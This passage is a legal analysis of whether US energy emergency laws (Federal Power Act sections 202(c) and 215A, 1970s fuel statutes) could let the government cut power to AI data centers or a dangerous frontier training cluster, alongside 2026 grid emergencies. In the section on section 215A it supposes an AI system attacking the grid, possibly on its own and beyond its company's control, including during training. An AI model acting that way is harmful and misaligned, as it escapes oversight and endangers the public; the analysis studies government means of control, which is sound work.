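In May, PJM managed with paid demand response, including about 710 MW around Baltimore, Washington and the part of Virginia that Dominion serves. PJM (2026) later reported that it would have needed the backup generators if it had lost a large power plant or transmission facility critical to that area.

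PJM came closest on July 2. *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) put that day's peak at a record 168,158 MW before demand reductions. Breakdowns had taken out 18,100 MW of generation, compared with a seasonal norm of 12,800 MW. Rives reported that PJM used every available generator. Customers in the paid program cut demand by about 6,113 MW.

That evening, PJM issued the first stage of notice, an Emergency Use of Backup Generator Warning, for the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion areas. PJM told large customers to be ready to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes if instructed. It never gave that instruction, according to *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* (Hanson, 2026), published by the regional body that oversees reliability in much of PJM's territory. The Department of Energy extended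 the order the next day in *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), in which Wright wrote that conditions had "nearly compelled" PJM to use the generators.

Some backup generators probably did run on July 2, but as paid participants in PJM's demand response program. PJM's *Demand Response Operations* (2026) says one category of the program consists of customers' own generators whose permits let them run only once PJM has declared level 2, which it did that day. DOE's orders extend to customers who never enrolled in the program.

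During the next heat wave, in mid-July, PJM did not go beyond level 1, partly because wildfire smoke kept temperatures 2 to 7 degrees below the forecast (Dajewski, 2026, *July Hot Weather Operations*). The pollution waivers in the same DOE order were used much more, with 23 generating units running beyond their permit limits for a combined 692 hours.

On July 22, the day after that order expired, data centers in Northern Virginia tripped offline, removing 3.8 GW of load from the grid. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reported that it was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history. No DOE order caused it, but it shows that large amounts of data center load can leave the grid very quickly. PJM responded by considering rules that would keep data centers connected through brief disturbances.

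There are no public reports that the later SPP, Duke and PJM orders have been used. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than PJM's accounts of May and July, because operators report to DOE rather than the public.

### Diesel pollution

Many backup diesel generators have weaker pollution controls than power plants. They emit nitrogen oxides and fine soot close to the ground, often near homes. Summer orders are a particular concern because nitrogen oxides help form smog in hot, sunny weather, when grid operators are also most likely to need the generators.

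The Center for Progressive Reform (2026) objects that states exempt backup generators partly because they expect the generators to run rarely. That may no longer be true if DOE makes the generators a regular part of grid operations, and the Center suggests that states may want to reconsider the exemptions. But while an order is in effect, the 2015 amendments protect owners from state penalties for following it.

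Wright has been dismissive of concerns about diesel pollution. E&E News' *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* quotes him as saying that it was "just nuts" to have 35 GW of generators that nobody could turn on. A better reply is that the orders let PJM use the generators only when the likely alternative is a blackout, and blackouts also kill people and make hospitals and businesses start their diesel engines. So far PJM's orders have caused no known diesel pollution at data centers. The objection would be much stronger if operators used the generators every summer to avoid building enough supply.

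Fairness is another argument for the orders. Data centers are the main source of new demand in PJM, so it seems reasonable for them to switch to their own generators before households lose power, although the people who live beside the generators would bear much of the harm.

### Wear, fuel and contracts

Running backup generators for longer means more maintenance, and a site already running on them has lost its usual protection. If an engine fails, the operator would want to return the site to the grid when the grid has the least power to spare. But operators already test these engines regularly, and a few extra hours a year should not wear them out.

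Fuel is a bigger constraint at the scale of an AI cluster. A large diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour. On July 2, some of PJM's paid demand reductions lasted eight hours. A 500 MW data center running on diesel for that long would burn about 280,000 gallons, or some thirty tanker trucks' worth. A site with a day's fuel in its tanks could do this once, but several hot days in a row would require steady deliveries.

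Contracts may cause the most trouble. Many AI companies rent space from a landlord who runs the generators and promises nearly continuous power. If a generator failed while running on PJM's orders, the tenant could blame the landlord and the landlord could blame the order. The 2015 protection from environmental liability would not settle that dispute. In *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm Gibson Dunn expects companies to focus more on this risk when they negotiate contracts, and to check whether a proposed site is in a part of the grid that runs short of power at peak times.

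New contracts can assign the risk in advance, so this problem should shrink over time. Payment is harder to resolve. The orders refer to rate recovery, but a data center that sells no electricity has no obvious tariff for recovering its costs. A neighboring data center that enrolled its generators in PJM's demand response program gets paid for doing much the same thing. PJM could reduce this unfairness by enrolling more data centers, if their air permits allowed it.

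## Could a section 202(c) order cut off a frontier training cluster?

If electricity is plentiful, DOE probably could not use a section 202(c) order to cut off a frontier training cluster on the grounds that the AI system is dangerous. In a real shortage, DOE could probably have a cluster disconnected from the grid for a few hours, but the cluster could keep training with power from its own generators. A war would make an order easier to defend, though the order would still require a strained reading of the statute.

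DOE has never issued a section 202(c) order cutting off a frontier training cluster, so no court has ruled on one, and no lawyer, official or AI policy group appears to have published an analysis. Some writers on AI safety want governments to have emergency authority to cut power to particular AI sites, but they treat it as authority governments would have to create. Any answer is therefore an inference from the statute, the Campbell ruling and earlier orders.

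The argument for an order has four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. Trigger: a dangerous AI system can be an "emergency" under section 202(c).
2. Remedy: the power to "require" generation, delivery, interchange or transmission includes the power to forbid them.
3. Target: DOE can give the order to whoever supplies the cluster.
4. Duration: the order can last long enough to matter.

### Trigger: must the electricity supply be at risk?

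The phrase "other causes" is the best basis for arguing that a dangerous AI system could trigger an order. Congress put no explicit limit on the phrase, and a system that might help someone kill thousands of people is more obviously an emergency, in the ordinary sense of the word, than the retirement of a coal plant. It might also meet part of the test from the Campbell ruling, that the situation must need immediate action by DOE rather than the states, because few states employ anyone who could judge whether a frontier model is dangerous.

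An order cutting off a training cluster would have trouble meeting the rest of that test. The D.C. Circuit tied the section to harm from "inadequate electricity supply", and a training run in a region with ample power threatens no such harm. DOE's 1981 definition of an emergency has much the same limit. DOE could amend its regulations quickly, because agencies can skip public comment when they have good cause, but doing so wouldn't change the court's interpretation of the statute.

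The full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court could overturn the ruling, but that might not do much to support an order cutting off a training cluster. DOE and opponents such as the Public Interest Organizations, the environmental groups that challenged a later Campbell order, disagreed about how close a shortage must be, but both sides were arguing about electricity. A win for DOE would give the Secretary more freedom to issue orders based on predicted shortages. It would not obviously extend the section to other kinds of danger.

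An order based on environmental damage would be a novel use of section 202(c), according to the Congressional Research Service. An order based on the danger of an AI system would be further from the statute, because pollution comes from the power plants that the section covers.

The National Emergencies Act lets a president declare an AI emergency without making any particular findings, as Kranz explains, but the declaration would not replace the finding that DOE must make under section 202(c).

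The Secretary might instead describe the cluster as a threat to the grid. If a new 1,000 MW load left a region short of power, it could count as a sudden increase in demand. But the emergency would then be the shortage, and would end when supply recovered, however dangerous the model was. Evidence that an AI system was about to attack the grid would fit section 202(c) much better, because a successful attack would cut the supply of electricity.

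### Remedy: can DOE forbid delivery?

About three weeks after the Campbell ruling, the Congressional Research Service still wrote that DOE can order "almost any change" to the operation of the electricity system. DOE has occasionally taken a similarly broad view. In May 2025, it ordered Puerto Rico's utility to clear vegetation around certain transmission lines, which helps the lines carry power but is not on the statute's list.

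The D.C. Circuit described the power more narrowly, as authority to "briefly compel generation or interconnection". In another passage, it summarized what DOE can order as "connection of facilities and provision of electricity". Neither description covers an order to stop providing electricity. However, the court was not deciding whether DOE could issue such an order, and a later court could treat these phrases as loose summaries.

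The Department of Energy's reading of section 202(c) is closer to the court's than to the Congressional Research Service's. In its May 2026 order for PJM, the department described the statute as granting authority over "the operation of generation, delivery, and transmission resources".

The narrower reading seems better, even though a government can "require" someone to stop doing something. Congress listed what DOE may require, and the list includes delivery but not refusing to deliver. Congress has been explicit when it wanted to give a power to forbid. For example, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most American sanctions, lets the president "prevent or prohibit" certain transactions.

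The argument for a cutoff is stronger when power is scarce, because an order to deliver electricity to one place leaves less for others. Section 202(b) bars FERC from ordering an exchange that would impair a utility's service to its own customers. Section 202(c) has no such limit, so Congress presumably accepted that emergency orders might leave some customers worse off. The Secretary could order a utility to deliver its remaining power to homes, hospitals and water pumps, and a data center would lose its supply as a result.

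This argument fails when the utility has enough power to serve everyone, because cutting off the data center does not help it deliver electricity to anyone else.

Stopping a training run would usually require shutting down the site's own generators as well as cutting its grid power. DOE has apparently never used section 202(c) to curtail even an ordinary power plant, although grid operators routinely do so when lines are overloaded. DOE's orders to data centers have instead required their generators to run.

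DOE may be able to take on-site power from a cluster indirectly, by requiring an AI company's gas plant to send its output to the grid under the logic of the 1941 Carolina Aluminum order. Such an order would take electricity away from the chips by requiring generation and delivery, which the statute plainly covers. DOE would still need a real shortage, because it would have to explain why the grid needed the power.

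### Target: who can receive the order?

A section 202(c) order would be hard to direct at a data center that only buys electricity, because DOE's regulations, which PJM (2024) reproduced for its members, cover owners and operators of power facilities, not buyers. The Secretary of Energy would do better to order the grid operator or utility to cut off the data center, since their staff can open the breaker.

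A data center's objection that retail service is a state matter would probably fail in a shortage, though no court has settled the question. Section 201(b) of the Federal Power Act generally excludes retail sales and local distribution from federal regulation. But it also generally excludes power plants, and section 202(c) expressly covers generation, so the exclusions can't fully apply to emergency orders. Section 202(c) also covers "delivery" without limiting it to wholesale.

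DOE's section 202(c) authority over publicly owned utilities is less certain. Environmental Defense Fund, Florida Rising, and Sierra Club's *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay* (2026) argued that DOE had no authority to order Orlando's city-owned utility to keep the Stanton coal unit available. Section 201(f) exempts states, their political subdivisions and the corporations they wholly own from this part of the Act unless a provision specifically mentions them, and section 202(c) does not. The groups rely on D.C. Circuit decisions from 2007 and 2014.

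The statute's text supports them. The next paragraph, section 202(d), does mention municipalities, so Congress evidently knew how to include municipalities when it wanted to. But DOE's regulations cover municipalities, and past orders have gone to public bodies, from two Florida cities in 1942 to Puerto Rico's utility in 2025. Those orders are fairly weak evidence if nobody objected at the time. The D.C. Circuit may have to decide the question now that the groups have sued over Stanton.

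If the groups are right, DOE may be unable to use section 202(c) to make TVA disconnect Colossus 2, the largest AI cluster in the country. Section 201(f) also exempts the United States and its wholly owned corporations, and TVA, which supplies the site's grid power, is a federal corporation. The president does have other ways to influence TVA.

Section 202(c) probably applies in Texas. The Congressional Research Service lists seven events since 2005 for which DOE issued orders covering the state. However, Texas grid operators and utilities had little reason to question DOE's authority, because those orders gave them help or flexibility. An AI company facing a cutoff could argue that the section does not extend to a grid almost entirely within one state.

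An islanded site has no utility for DOE to instruct, so DOE would have to order the owner to shut down its own plant. Using section 202(c) to curtail a generator is untested, and the order would also have to contend with DOE's 1981 assurance to factories that make their own power. Section 201(b) also excludes lines carrying electricity "consumed wholly by the transmitter", which describes an islanded data center well. DOE could try to order a connection to the grid and then require the plant to export, but building a line for hundreds of megawatts would take far too long in an emergency.

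In July 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidance that the federal acid rain program does not cover power plants "not connected in any way to the larger electricity grid", according to WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026). EPA's only example was a planned plant of about 500 MW for a single data center. The guidance does not bind DOE, and other air pollution rules still apply to these plants. WilmerHale also advises owners to check whether a later grid connection would change their status. Such a connection would also make it easier for DOE to issue a section 202(c) order.

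The table applies this to four sites. The obstacles are inferences, and they concern only who can receive the order.

| Site | Grid supply | Main obstacle | Supply left after a grid cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Indiana Michigan Power, a private utility | None specific to this site | Diesel backup |
| Abilene, Texas | The ERCOT grid | A possible objection based on the grid's separation from other states | At least 360 MW of gas turbines |
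| Colossus 2, Memphis | TVA | Section 201(f) | Its own gas plant, with permits for 1.2 GW |
| Stargate Frontier, Texas (under construction) | None | No utility to order | All of it |

### Duration: how long could an order last?

An order that only told a utility to stop serving a cluster might not conflict with environmental rules. The 90-day limit would then not apply, and the order could have no fixed end date. If DOE expected the site to run its diesel engines beyond their permitted hours, the limit might apply. A stricter order that also barred the site from running the engines would probably avoid the limit.

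The need for a continuing emergency is a tighter constraint. The Michigan Attorney General, challenging the May 2026 Campbell order, argued that DOE's actions must go no further than the emergency requires. In a heat wave, that would limit an order to hours or days. The danger from an AI system has no such natural end, because the company could resume training as soon as the power returned.

A company's plan to build a dangerous model would look like a continuing problem, similar to the dependence on foreign oil that the D.C. Circuit distinguished from temporary emergencies in *Richmond Power & Light*. DOE could reply that it wanted the power off for only two or three weeks while Congress or another agency acted. That would answer the objection about duration but not the objections about the trigger or the remedy.

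### Three cases

If a private utility in PJM's region supplies a 1,000 MW cluster that has full backup generation, the target premise is relatively easy to establish, and the outcome depends mainly on the trigger and the remedy.

| | Heat wave with a real shortage | Dangerous training run with ample power | The same run during a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Met | Not met under the Campbell ruling | Probably met by the war itself |
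| Remedy | Probably available, to send power to other customers | Probably unavailable | Doubtful |
| Duration | Hours or days | No clear end | Possibly as long as the war |
| Likely verdict | Lawful, but training can continue | Unlawful | Probably unlawful, but judges might hesitate to block it |

In the heat wave, PJM expects to be 1,000 MW short on an August afternoon. Weather is the usual reason for these orders, accounting for 23 of the 39 events since 2000 that the Congressional Research Service counted. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Spotlight PA (2026) that on the most extreme days "there can be challenges to supply enough energy to everyone". DOE could probably direct the utility to disconnect the cluster before cutting off any households. The order would respond to a shortage within hours and free the power that other customers needed. This is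 an inference, because Wright did not expressly grant the disconnection authority that PJM requested in May.

But the order would not stop a training run at a site with full backup power. Once the cluster is off the grid, running it on backup generators does not worsen the shortage, so DOE would have no supply-related reason to forbid the generators. A site without full backup would have to slow down or stop, but that would be a side effect of the order, and the interruption would have to end when the shortage did.

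PJM can also shed firm load without a DOE order. An order would be most useful for deciding which customers lose power first, and it would give the utility some political cover for cutting off a data center.

In the second case, it is a mild day in April and PJM has plenty of power. Government scientists have tested a partly trained model and believe it could soon help terrorists make a biological weapon, but the company refuses to pause training. The need for action may be urgent, but no one is about to lose electricity, so under the Campbell ruling this does not appear to be an emergency under section 202(c). Cutting off the cluster also would not help supply power to anyone else. DOE would very likely lose in court. It might well lose even if the full D.C. Circuit overturned the Campbell ruling, because that dispute did not involve an order to withhold power.

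The trigger is different in wartime, because the statute's war clause does not mention a shortage. The D.C. Circuit referred to "times of war or other 'emergency' situations", which suggests it considers war one kind of emergency. On that reading, the Secretary could argue that an order "best meets" the emergency if it helps the war effort, for example by stopping a model that an enemy had stolen or sabotaged.

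The remedy remains the weak point. The court's phrase about briefly compelling generation or interconnection is in the same sentence, so it covers wartime too. Practice during the Second World War supports that reading, since the Federal Power Commission used the section to send electricity to arms production, while the War Production Board relied on a different statute to ban some uses of electricity. An order would be much stronger if weapons factories were short of power and DOE sent them the cluster's share, but that would again be a response to a shortage.

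The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argues that the president's war powers would justify taking some control of the leading AI companies. This is a much broader claim than one about section 202(c). The main precedent against the article's claim is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A Secretary using section 202(c) could at least cite a statute, but would still have to show that it covered the order.

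The government might also prefer to keep the cluster running during a war. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) treats power failures at AI data centers as a threat to the national functions that depend on those centers. It calls for at least $500 billion of additional investment by 2030, mostly in generation. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Energy Emergency Enables Urgent Infrastructure Moves* proposes using section 202(c) to force utilities to connect critical infrastructure loads faster. Requiring a connection would be a more natural use of the statute than ordering a cutoff.

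### Could DOE use a shortage as an excuse?

A Secretary of Energy who was worried about an AI model might wait for a heat wave and cite the electricity shortage instead. Judges call a false official reason a pretext, and the Supreme Court rejected one in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Commerce Secretary had said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the evidence showed that he had decided to add the question first and then looked for an agency to request it.

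The Court also accepted that officials often have additional motives and that this alone does not make a decision unlawful. A Secretary who disliked a training run could therefore still order a cutoff during a shortage, if the shortage was the real reason. That reason would be hard to believe if the Secretary refused the company's offer to run entirely on its own generators, which would relieve the grid just as much, or kept the site disconnected after the weather cooled. Cutting off one cluster while similar sites nearby kept their power would also look suspicious.

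Proving pretext would be harder than in the census case, where a trial judge allowed the challengers to gather extra evidence. Challenges to section 202(c) orders go directly to an appeals court, which normally relies on the record DOE compiled. Public statements could provide the missing evidence. A Secretary who had spent weeks warning about an AI model would struggle to persuade judges that the order was meant to address electricity demand.

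DOE probably fails to meet the section 202(c) trigger if it openly says the order is meant to stop a dangerous AI system, but if it instead cites a shortage that is not its real reason, it risks losing in court because the stated reason is false.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political significance. *The President and the Power Grid* argues that judges could apply the doctrine to the coal plant orders and cites *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) as confirmation that emergency statutes are not exempt. Justice Amy Coney Barrett has suggested that an agency regulating "outside its wheelhouse" is another warning sign.

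This doctrine would be a stronger objection to an AI cutoff than to the coal orders. DOE has used section 202(c) to keep power plants open before, as it did at Potomac River, but never to decide which computations are too dangerous to run. The essay recounts that during Trump's first term, DOE considered using the section to save unprofitable coal and nuclear plants but worried that it lacked the authority. DOE should have more doubts about applying the section to AI models.

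DOE could reply that one order against one site for a week is a smaller claim of power than a program to halt AI development, and the essay accepts that a coal order may not have major significance by itself. DOE also knows more about advanced computing than most agencies, since its national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has questioned whether the doctrine should apply to national security in the same way, which would help DOE most in the wartime case.

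These replies might save an order that was otherwise legally sound. They would not supply the missing trigger or remedy, so a court could reject most AI cutoffs without considering the doctrine.

### Would the government have to pay?

Section 202(c) has no procedure for paying a customer that loses its supply, so an AI company would probably seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The owners of the Craig plant in Colorado have made a similar claim. *The President and the Power Grid* notes that the chief executive of one owner called DOE's order an unconstitutional taking because it forces the owners to run an uneconomic plant.

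The Supreme Court's older cases suggest that the result would depend on what DOE took:

- In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, so a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Court ruled that the government did not owe the customer anything.
- In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government had requisitioned hydroelectric power at Niagara Falls during the First World War, which deprived a paper mill of water that it had a right to use. The government had to pay.
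- In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the War Production Board had ordered gold mines to close so that their workers would move to more useful mines. The Court found no taking, partly because the government had not taken possession of the mines.

A data center that lost its utility service would most resemble the steel customer or the gold mines, and would probably receive no compensation. If DOE diverted power from the company's own turbines to the grid, the company's claim would be much stronger and closer to the paper mill's. These are rough analogies, and the Court has changed its approach to takings since 1958.

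A claim for compensation would not restore the power, because the company would normally pursue it in a separate court and wait years for the money. But keeping tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips idle for weeks would be expensive, and the prospect of a large bill might make a Secretary more cautious.

### A cutoff is faster than a court

Once a utility agrees to act, its staff can disconnect a site within minutes. DOE can also issue an order quickly. Judges generally take much longer to rule, as these cases show.

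| Action | Time taken |
|---|---|
| DOE approves ERCOT's backup-generation request, January 2026 | Same day |
| DOE approves PJM's backup-generation request, May 2026 | One day |
| D.C. Circuit temporarily blocks a FERC order, 2022 | Less than eight weeks from the order |
| Supreme Court rules against the steel mill seizure, 1952 | 55 days from the seizure |
| DOE answers objections to the first Campbell order, 2025 | 108 days from the order |
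| D.C. Circuit rules on the first Campbell order, 2026 | 476 days from the order |

DOE's rehearing process would be of little use to a company whose power was already off. DOE answered the objections to the first Campbell order 18 days after that order had expired. It did not fully answer the objections to the second, issued in August 2025, until January 21, 2026, nine weeks after that order ended. A company can go to court after 30 days without an answer, but that is still a long time for a cluster to stand idle.

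The company would therefore ask for an emergency stay, which suspends an order while the case continues. The D.C. Circuit's *In re: NTE Connecticut* (2022) shows how this could work. FERC had ended a developer's right to sell capacity from a planned power plant, and the developer was about to miss an auction. The developer petitioned under the All Writs Act, which lets courts protect their ability to decide a case later. According to the summary on Justia, FERC acted in January and the court suspended its order in February, finding that FERC had probably failed to explain its decision and that the developer would suffer irreparable harm.

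Judges can act even faster by issuing a brief "administrative" stay within hours or days, which keeps matters as they are while they read the arguments. The company would have to show that it was likely to win and would suffer harm that a later ruling could not repair. Judges usually consider lost money repairable, but the company could reasonably reply that it might never recover the money from the government.

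The judges would also consider the public interest, which could matter more than any other factor. If the grid had ample power and the Secretary claimed no danger, they would probably restore the supply quickly. If the Secretary presented credible evidence that the model could cause mass casualties, they might leave the power off for days or weeks even if they doubted that section 202(c) allowed the order. Judges can disagree about emergency relief even when nobody's life is at stake, as in the Connecticut case, where Judge Robert Wilkins dissented. He later sat on the Campbell panel.

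An unlawful order could therefore still interrupt a training run for a while if the utility obeyed it and the site had no other power supply. That could be useful in a real AI emergency. It would also let a Secretary hurt an AI company for political reasons, and the company might be without power for weeks before a court intervened.

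## Which other federal energy powers could reach a data center?

Section 202(c) is a poor tool against a dangerous AI system mainly because it depends on a shortage of electricity. Other federal energy laws have different triggers, and Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which covers attacks on the grid, comes closest to fitting an AI emergency. DOE could probably use it to take a data center offline if an AI system there were attacking the grid, but not if the system were dangerous in some other way. The emergency powers over gas, oil and nuclear plants depend on a fuel shortage or a declaration by Congress. The government has more freedom where it sells the electricity or owns the land. However, among the four largest clusters, only Colossus 2 gets its grid power from a federal supplier, and none is on DOE land.

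### Section 215A and attacks on the grid

Congress added section 215A in December 2015, in the same law that amended section 202(c). It gives the Secretary of Energy extra powers during a "grid security emergency". The definition in the U.S. Code covers four causes:

- a malicious act using electronic communication, which includes most cyberattacks
- a malicious act using an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics
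- a geomagnetic storm, in which solar activity disturbs the Earth's magnetic field
- a direct physical attack

The attack or storm must also have significant adverse effects on the reliability of "critical electric infrastructure", meaning the parts of the high-voltage grid whose loss would harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Equipment that supplies certain defense sites counts too. An "imminent danger" of the attack and its effects is enough, so the government does not have to wait for an outage.

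The president must identify the emergency in writing and promptly explain it to Congress. No president appears to have done so, so lawyers have no orders or rulings to rely on.

Once the president has acted, the Secretary can order any measures he or she judges necessary to protect or restore reliability. Unlike section 202(c), section 215A does not list the measures DOE may require. DOE could order a utility to stop serving a customer, an owner to shut down its generators, or a company to disconnect its computers from the internet. Section 215A largely avoids the main legal weakness of a section 202(c) cutoff, which is the doubt about whether DOE can forbid delivery.

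Section 215A orders can go to NERC, to the regional bodies that enforce its standards, and to "any owner, user, or operator" of the critical infrastructure. Section 201(b)(2) also lists section 215A among the provisions that apply despite the Act's exemption for public bodies. DOE could therefore issue orders to TVA under section 215A even if section 202(c) does not cover TVA.

Each order lasts at most 15 days. The Secretary can reissue it any number of times, but the president must make a new written determination for each period. Under section 202(c), the Secretary can renew an order without involving the president.

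The eCFR's *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018) sets out DOE's process. An emergency council inside the department meets and makes recommendations, and DOE consults NERC, FERC, the industry, and the governments of Canada and Mexico if there is time. The Secretary can skip these steps when the situation is urgent. A company that receives an order can ask DOE to reconsider, but the Secretary has sole discretion over whether to suspend the order in the meantime.

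Formal challenges follow the same process as for section 202(c). DOE has 30 days to answer a challenge, and two consecutive orders could run their full length in that time. A company that wanted its power back sooner would again need an emergency stay.

It is less clear what would happen to a company that ignored an order. When commenters asked about DOE's enforcement powers during the rulemaking, the department replied in the Federal Register (2018) that it could use all the enforcement authority the law gives it, but it declined to settle specific questions about what that authority was.

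### An AI system attacks the grid from a known data center

Suppose malicious software starts opening breakers at substations across PJM's region, and investigators trace the commands to an AI system running in a 1,000 MW data center. Either someone is using the system to carry out the attack, or it is acting on its own and the company cannot or will not stop it.

If a person directed the attack, the trigger is easily met. If the system acted alone, the company could argue that "malicious" implies intent to harm, which a program pursuing some other goal, such as more computing power, lacks. This argument would probably fail, because the statute does not require that a human commit the act and judges would be very reluctant to overrule a president's finding during the attack.

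Section 215A would not cover an accident like the one in July 2026, when the Northern Virginia data centers tripped offline without anyone acting maliciously.

The measures must also be necessary to protect the grid. If the company cooperates, DOE does not need an order, because the company's staff can stop the program or disconnect the site from the internet in minutes. Cutting the power also erases the machines' working memory, which may hold the best evidence of what the system did, and DOE's rules mention evidence collection as one of the priorities that its orders should respect. Cutting the power becomes the better option if the company refuses to act or has lost control of its computers, because a utility can open a breaker without the company's help.

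An order to the utility would leave the site's batteries, diesel engines and gas turbines running. To shut those off, the Secretary would also need to issue an order to the data center itself. Even that would not end the attack if copies of the AI system were running elsewhere or its code was already inside the utilities' computers. DOE could send orders to several sites, but it would need a reason to think each one was part of the threat.

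This limits the use of section 215A against a training run. AI companies generally train new models on different machines from those that run finished models for customers. If a customer's copy of a model attacked the grid, DOE could act against the machines running that copy, but it would have little basis for stopping a training cluster in another state.

The training cluster would be the source of the attack mainly if the model attacked during training, for example while practicing computer tasks with internet access. DOE could then stop the cluster for as long as the president kept finding that the emergency continued. The company could petition to end the order by showing that the emergency was over and that it had taken the required precautions.

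Section 215A would not apply to a model that could help design a pathogen or break into banks, because the harm would not be to the grid. It is unclear whether it would apply to a model that is merely capable of attacking the grid, because "imminent danger" suggests some sign that an attack is coming. Evidence that thieves had stolen the model and were probing utilities' networks might be enough, but the attack would then come from the thieves' computers, and cutting power to the original cluster would not stop it.

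### Is a data center a "user" of the grid?

DOE can give the data center an order only if the data center is an owner, operator or user of critical electric infrastructure. The statute does not define "user", but a site that draws 1,000 MW from a transmission line is a user of the grid in the ordinary sense of the word.

Similar wording in section 215, the law on reliability standards, gives FERC jurisdiction over "all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system", as the law firm Nelson Mullins (2026) points out. For a long time this made little difference to customers, because duties under NERC's standards have come almost entirely from owning or operating power plants and transmission lines, according to Steptoe's *NERC releases proposed registration requirements for computational load customers*. A data center could cite that history to argue that Congress never meant "user" to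 include a customer.

FERC has recently weakened that argument. In July 2026, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) directed NERC to write mandatory standards for data centers and similar loads, and rules for registering the companies responsible, by the end of the year. FERC did not state that data centers are users. But section 215 lets it regulate only users, owners and operators, and a data center that owns no grid equipment could only be a user. (Many large sites also have their own high-voltage substations, which might make them owners.)

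NERC's drafts are consistent with this. In April, NERC (2026) proposed to register "the end-user or the entity that hosts end-users". The proposed standards would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100,000 volts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). The largest AI clusters far exceed that size. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted proposals to FERC in November. If FERC approves them, a company registered with NERC would struggle to deny that it is a user under section 215A.

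Section 215A requires FERC to help companies recover the cost of obeying an order if they cannot recover it from the electricity or services "sold by such owners, operators, or users". This wording is a decent argument against counting data centers as users, because it suggests that Congress thought of users as businesses that sell something over the grid, such as power traders. But it is fairly weak evidence, since Congress may just have repeated a stock phrase.

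A company could also argue that a line serving only its data center is local distribution, which the definition of the bulk-power system excludes. When DOE wrote its 2018 rules, a commenter asked it to adopt FERC's more technical definition of the high-voltage grid. DOE refused and kept the statute's wording, which leaves it more room to treat such a line as part of the system. Even if the line is local, the site still depends on the network behind it.

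A cluster connected to the transmission grid is therefore probably a user, while an off-grid site is not. This gap is odd when the threat is an attack on the grid, because an AI system at an off-grid site such as Stargate Frontier could send malicious commands over the internet as easily as one at a grid-connected site in Indiana. DOE could order utilities to defend themselves, but section 215A would give it no clear authority over the attacking site.

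Section 215A could also benefit a cluster. DOE designates facilities that are critical to national defense and vulnerable to losing their outside power supply. If the military came to depend on an AI cluster, DOE could designate it, and the Secretary could issue orders to protect its electricity during an attack. The cluster's owner would have to pay the extra cost.

### Gas and oil for on-site power plants

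Off-grid sites still need fuel, and most of them burn gas. In the 1970s, Congress gave the president several powers over energy shortages, according to the Congressional Research Service. The president could use at least two of them to cut off the fuel for a data center's own power plant.

Under Title III of the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978, the president can declare an emergency if a severe gas shortage threatens "high-priority" uses and other options have run out. These uses include homes, small businesses, and anything else whose loss of gas would endanger life, health or property. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the president can extend it. While it is in force, the government can authorize emergency purchases of gas and, if those are not enough, reallocate supplies to high-priority users.

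Congress had passed a temporary version in February 1977, when gas shortages during a bitter winter closed factories and schools. President Carter used it immediately to move gas to the eastern states. No president appears to have declared an emergency under the 1978 Act.

In a severe winter shortage, the government could probably use Title III to take gas from a data center. A gas plant supplying 1,000 MW burns roughly 200 million cubic feet a day, about as much as a few hundred thousand homes use on a very cold day, and an AI company would have trouble arguing that it needed the gas more than those households. Title III is therefore one of the few federal powers that could stop an islanded site. But it works only when others are short of gas, and the site would get its supply back afterward.

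Section 607 of the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, a related law of the same year, lets the president stop a power plant from burning gas during a similar shortage, but only if the plant can burn oil and enough oil is available. Such an order would make a cluster switch fuels without stopping it.

Section 404 of the Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act, also from 1978, has a stronger remedy. It lets the president prohibit a power plant or a "major fuel-burning installation" from using gas, oil or both as its main source of energy. Like Harry Garfield's 1918 order, the ban applies directly to whoever burns the fuel. Because the ban can cover oil, a president could try to stop a site from switching to diesel when its gas plant shut down. The company might reply that the Act makes allowances for fuel used to deal with certain outages.

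A large gas turbine at a data center should count as a power plant or a fuel-burning installation, depending on whether its owner sells the electricity. The owner of hundreds of small engines, like those at Stargate Frontier, might dispute how the Act's size thresholds apply to them.

Section 404 is unsuitable for most AI emergencies because the president must first declare a "severe energy supply interruption", according to the text reproduced by FindLaw. A separate statute defines this as a national energy shortage that may do major harm to national safety or the economy and that results from an interruption in petroleum supplies, sabotage or an act of God. An AI system that disabled the country's fuel pipelines might cause such a shortage, but a training run would not. An order also lasts no longer than the interruption, and to extend it past 90 days the president must issue a further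 order, which Congress can review.

Presidents have made this finding before, for example to release oil from the national reserve after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but none appears to have used it to ban a plant from burning gas or oil. Congress has also moved away from this type of control. In 1987, according to notes in the U.S. Code, it repealed a separate power that let the Secretary of Energy bar some existing industrial installations from using those fuels, though it kept the emergency power in section 404.

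### Nuclear power

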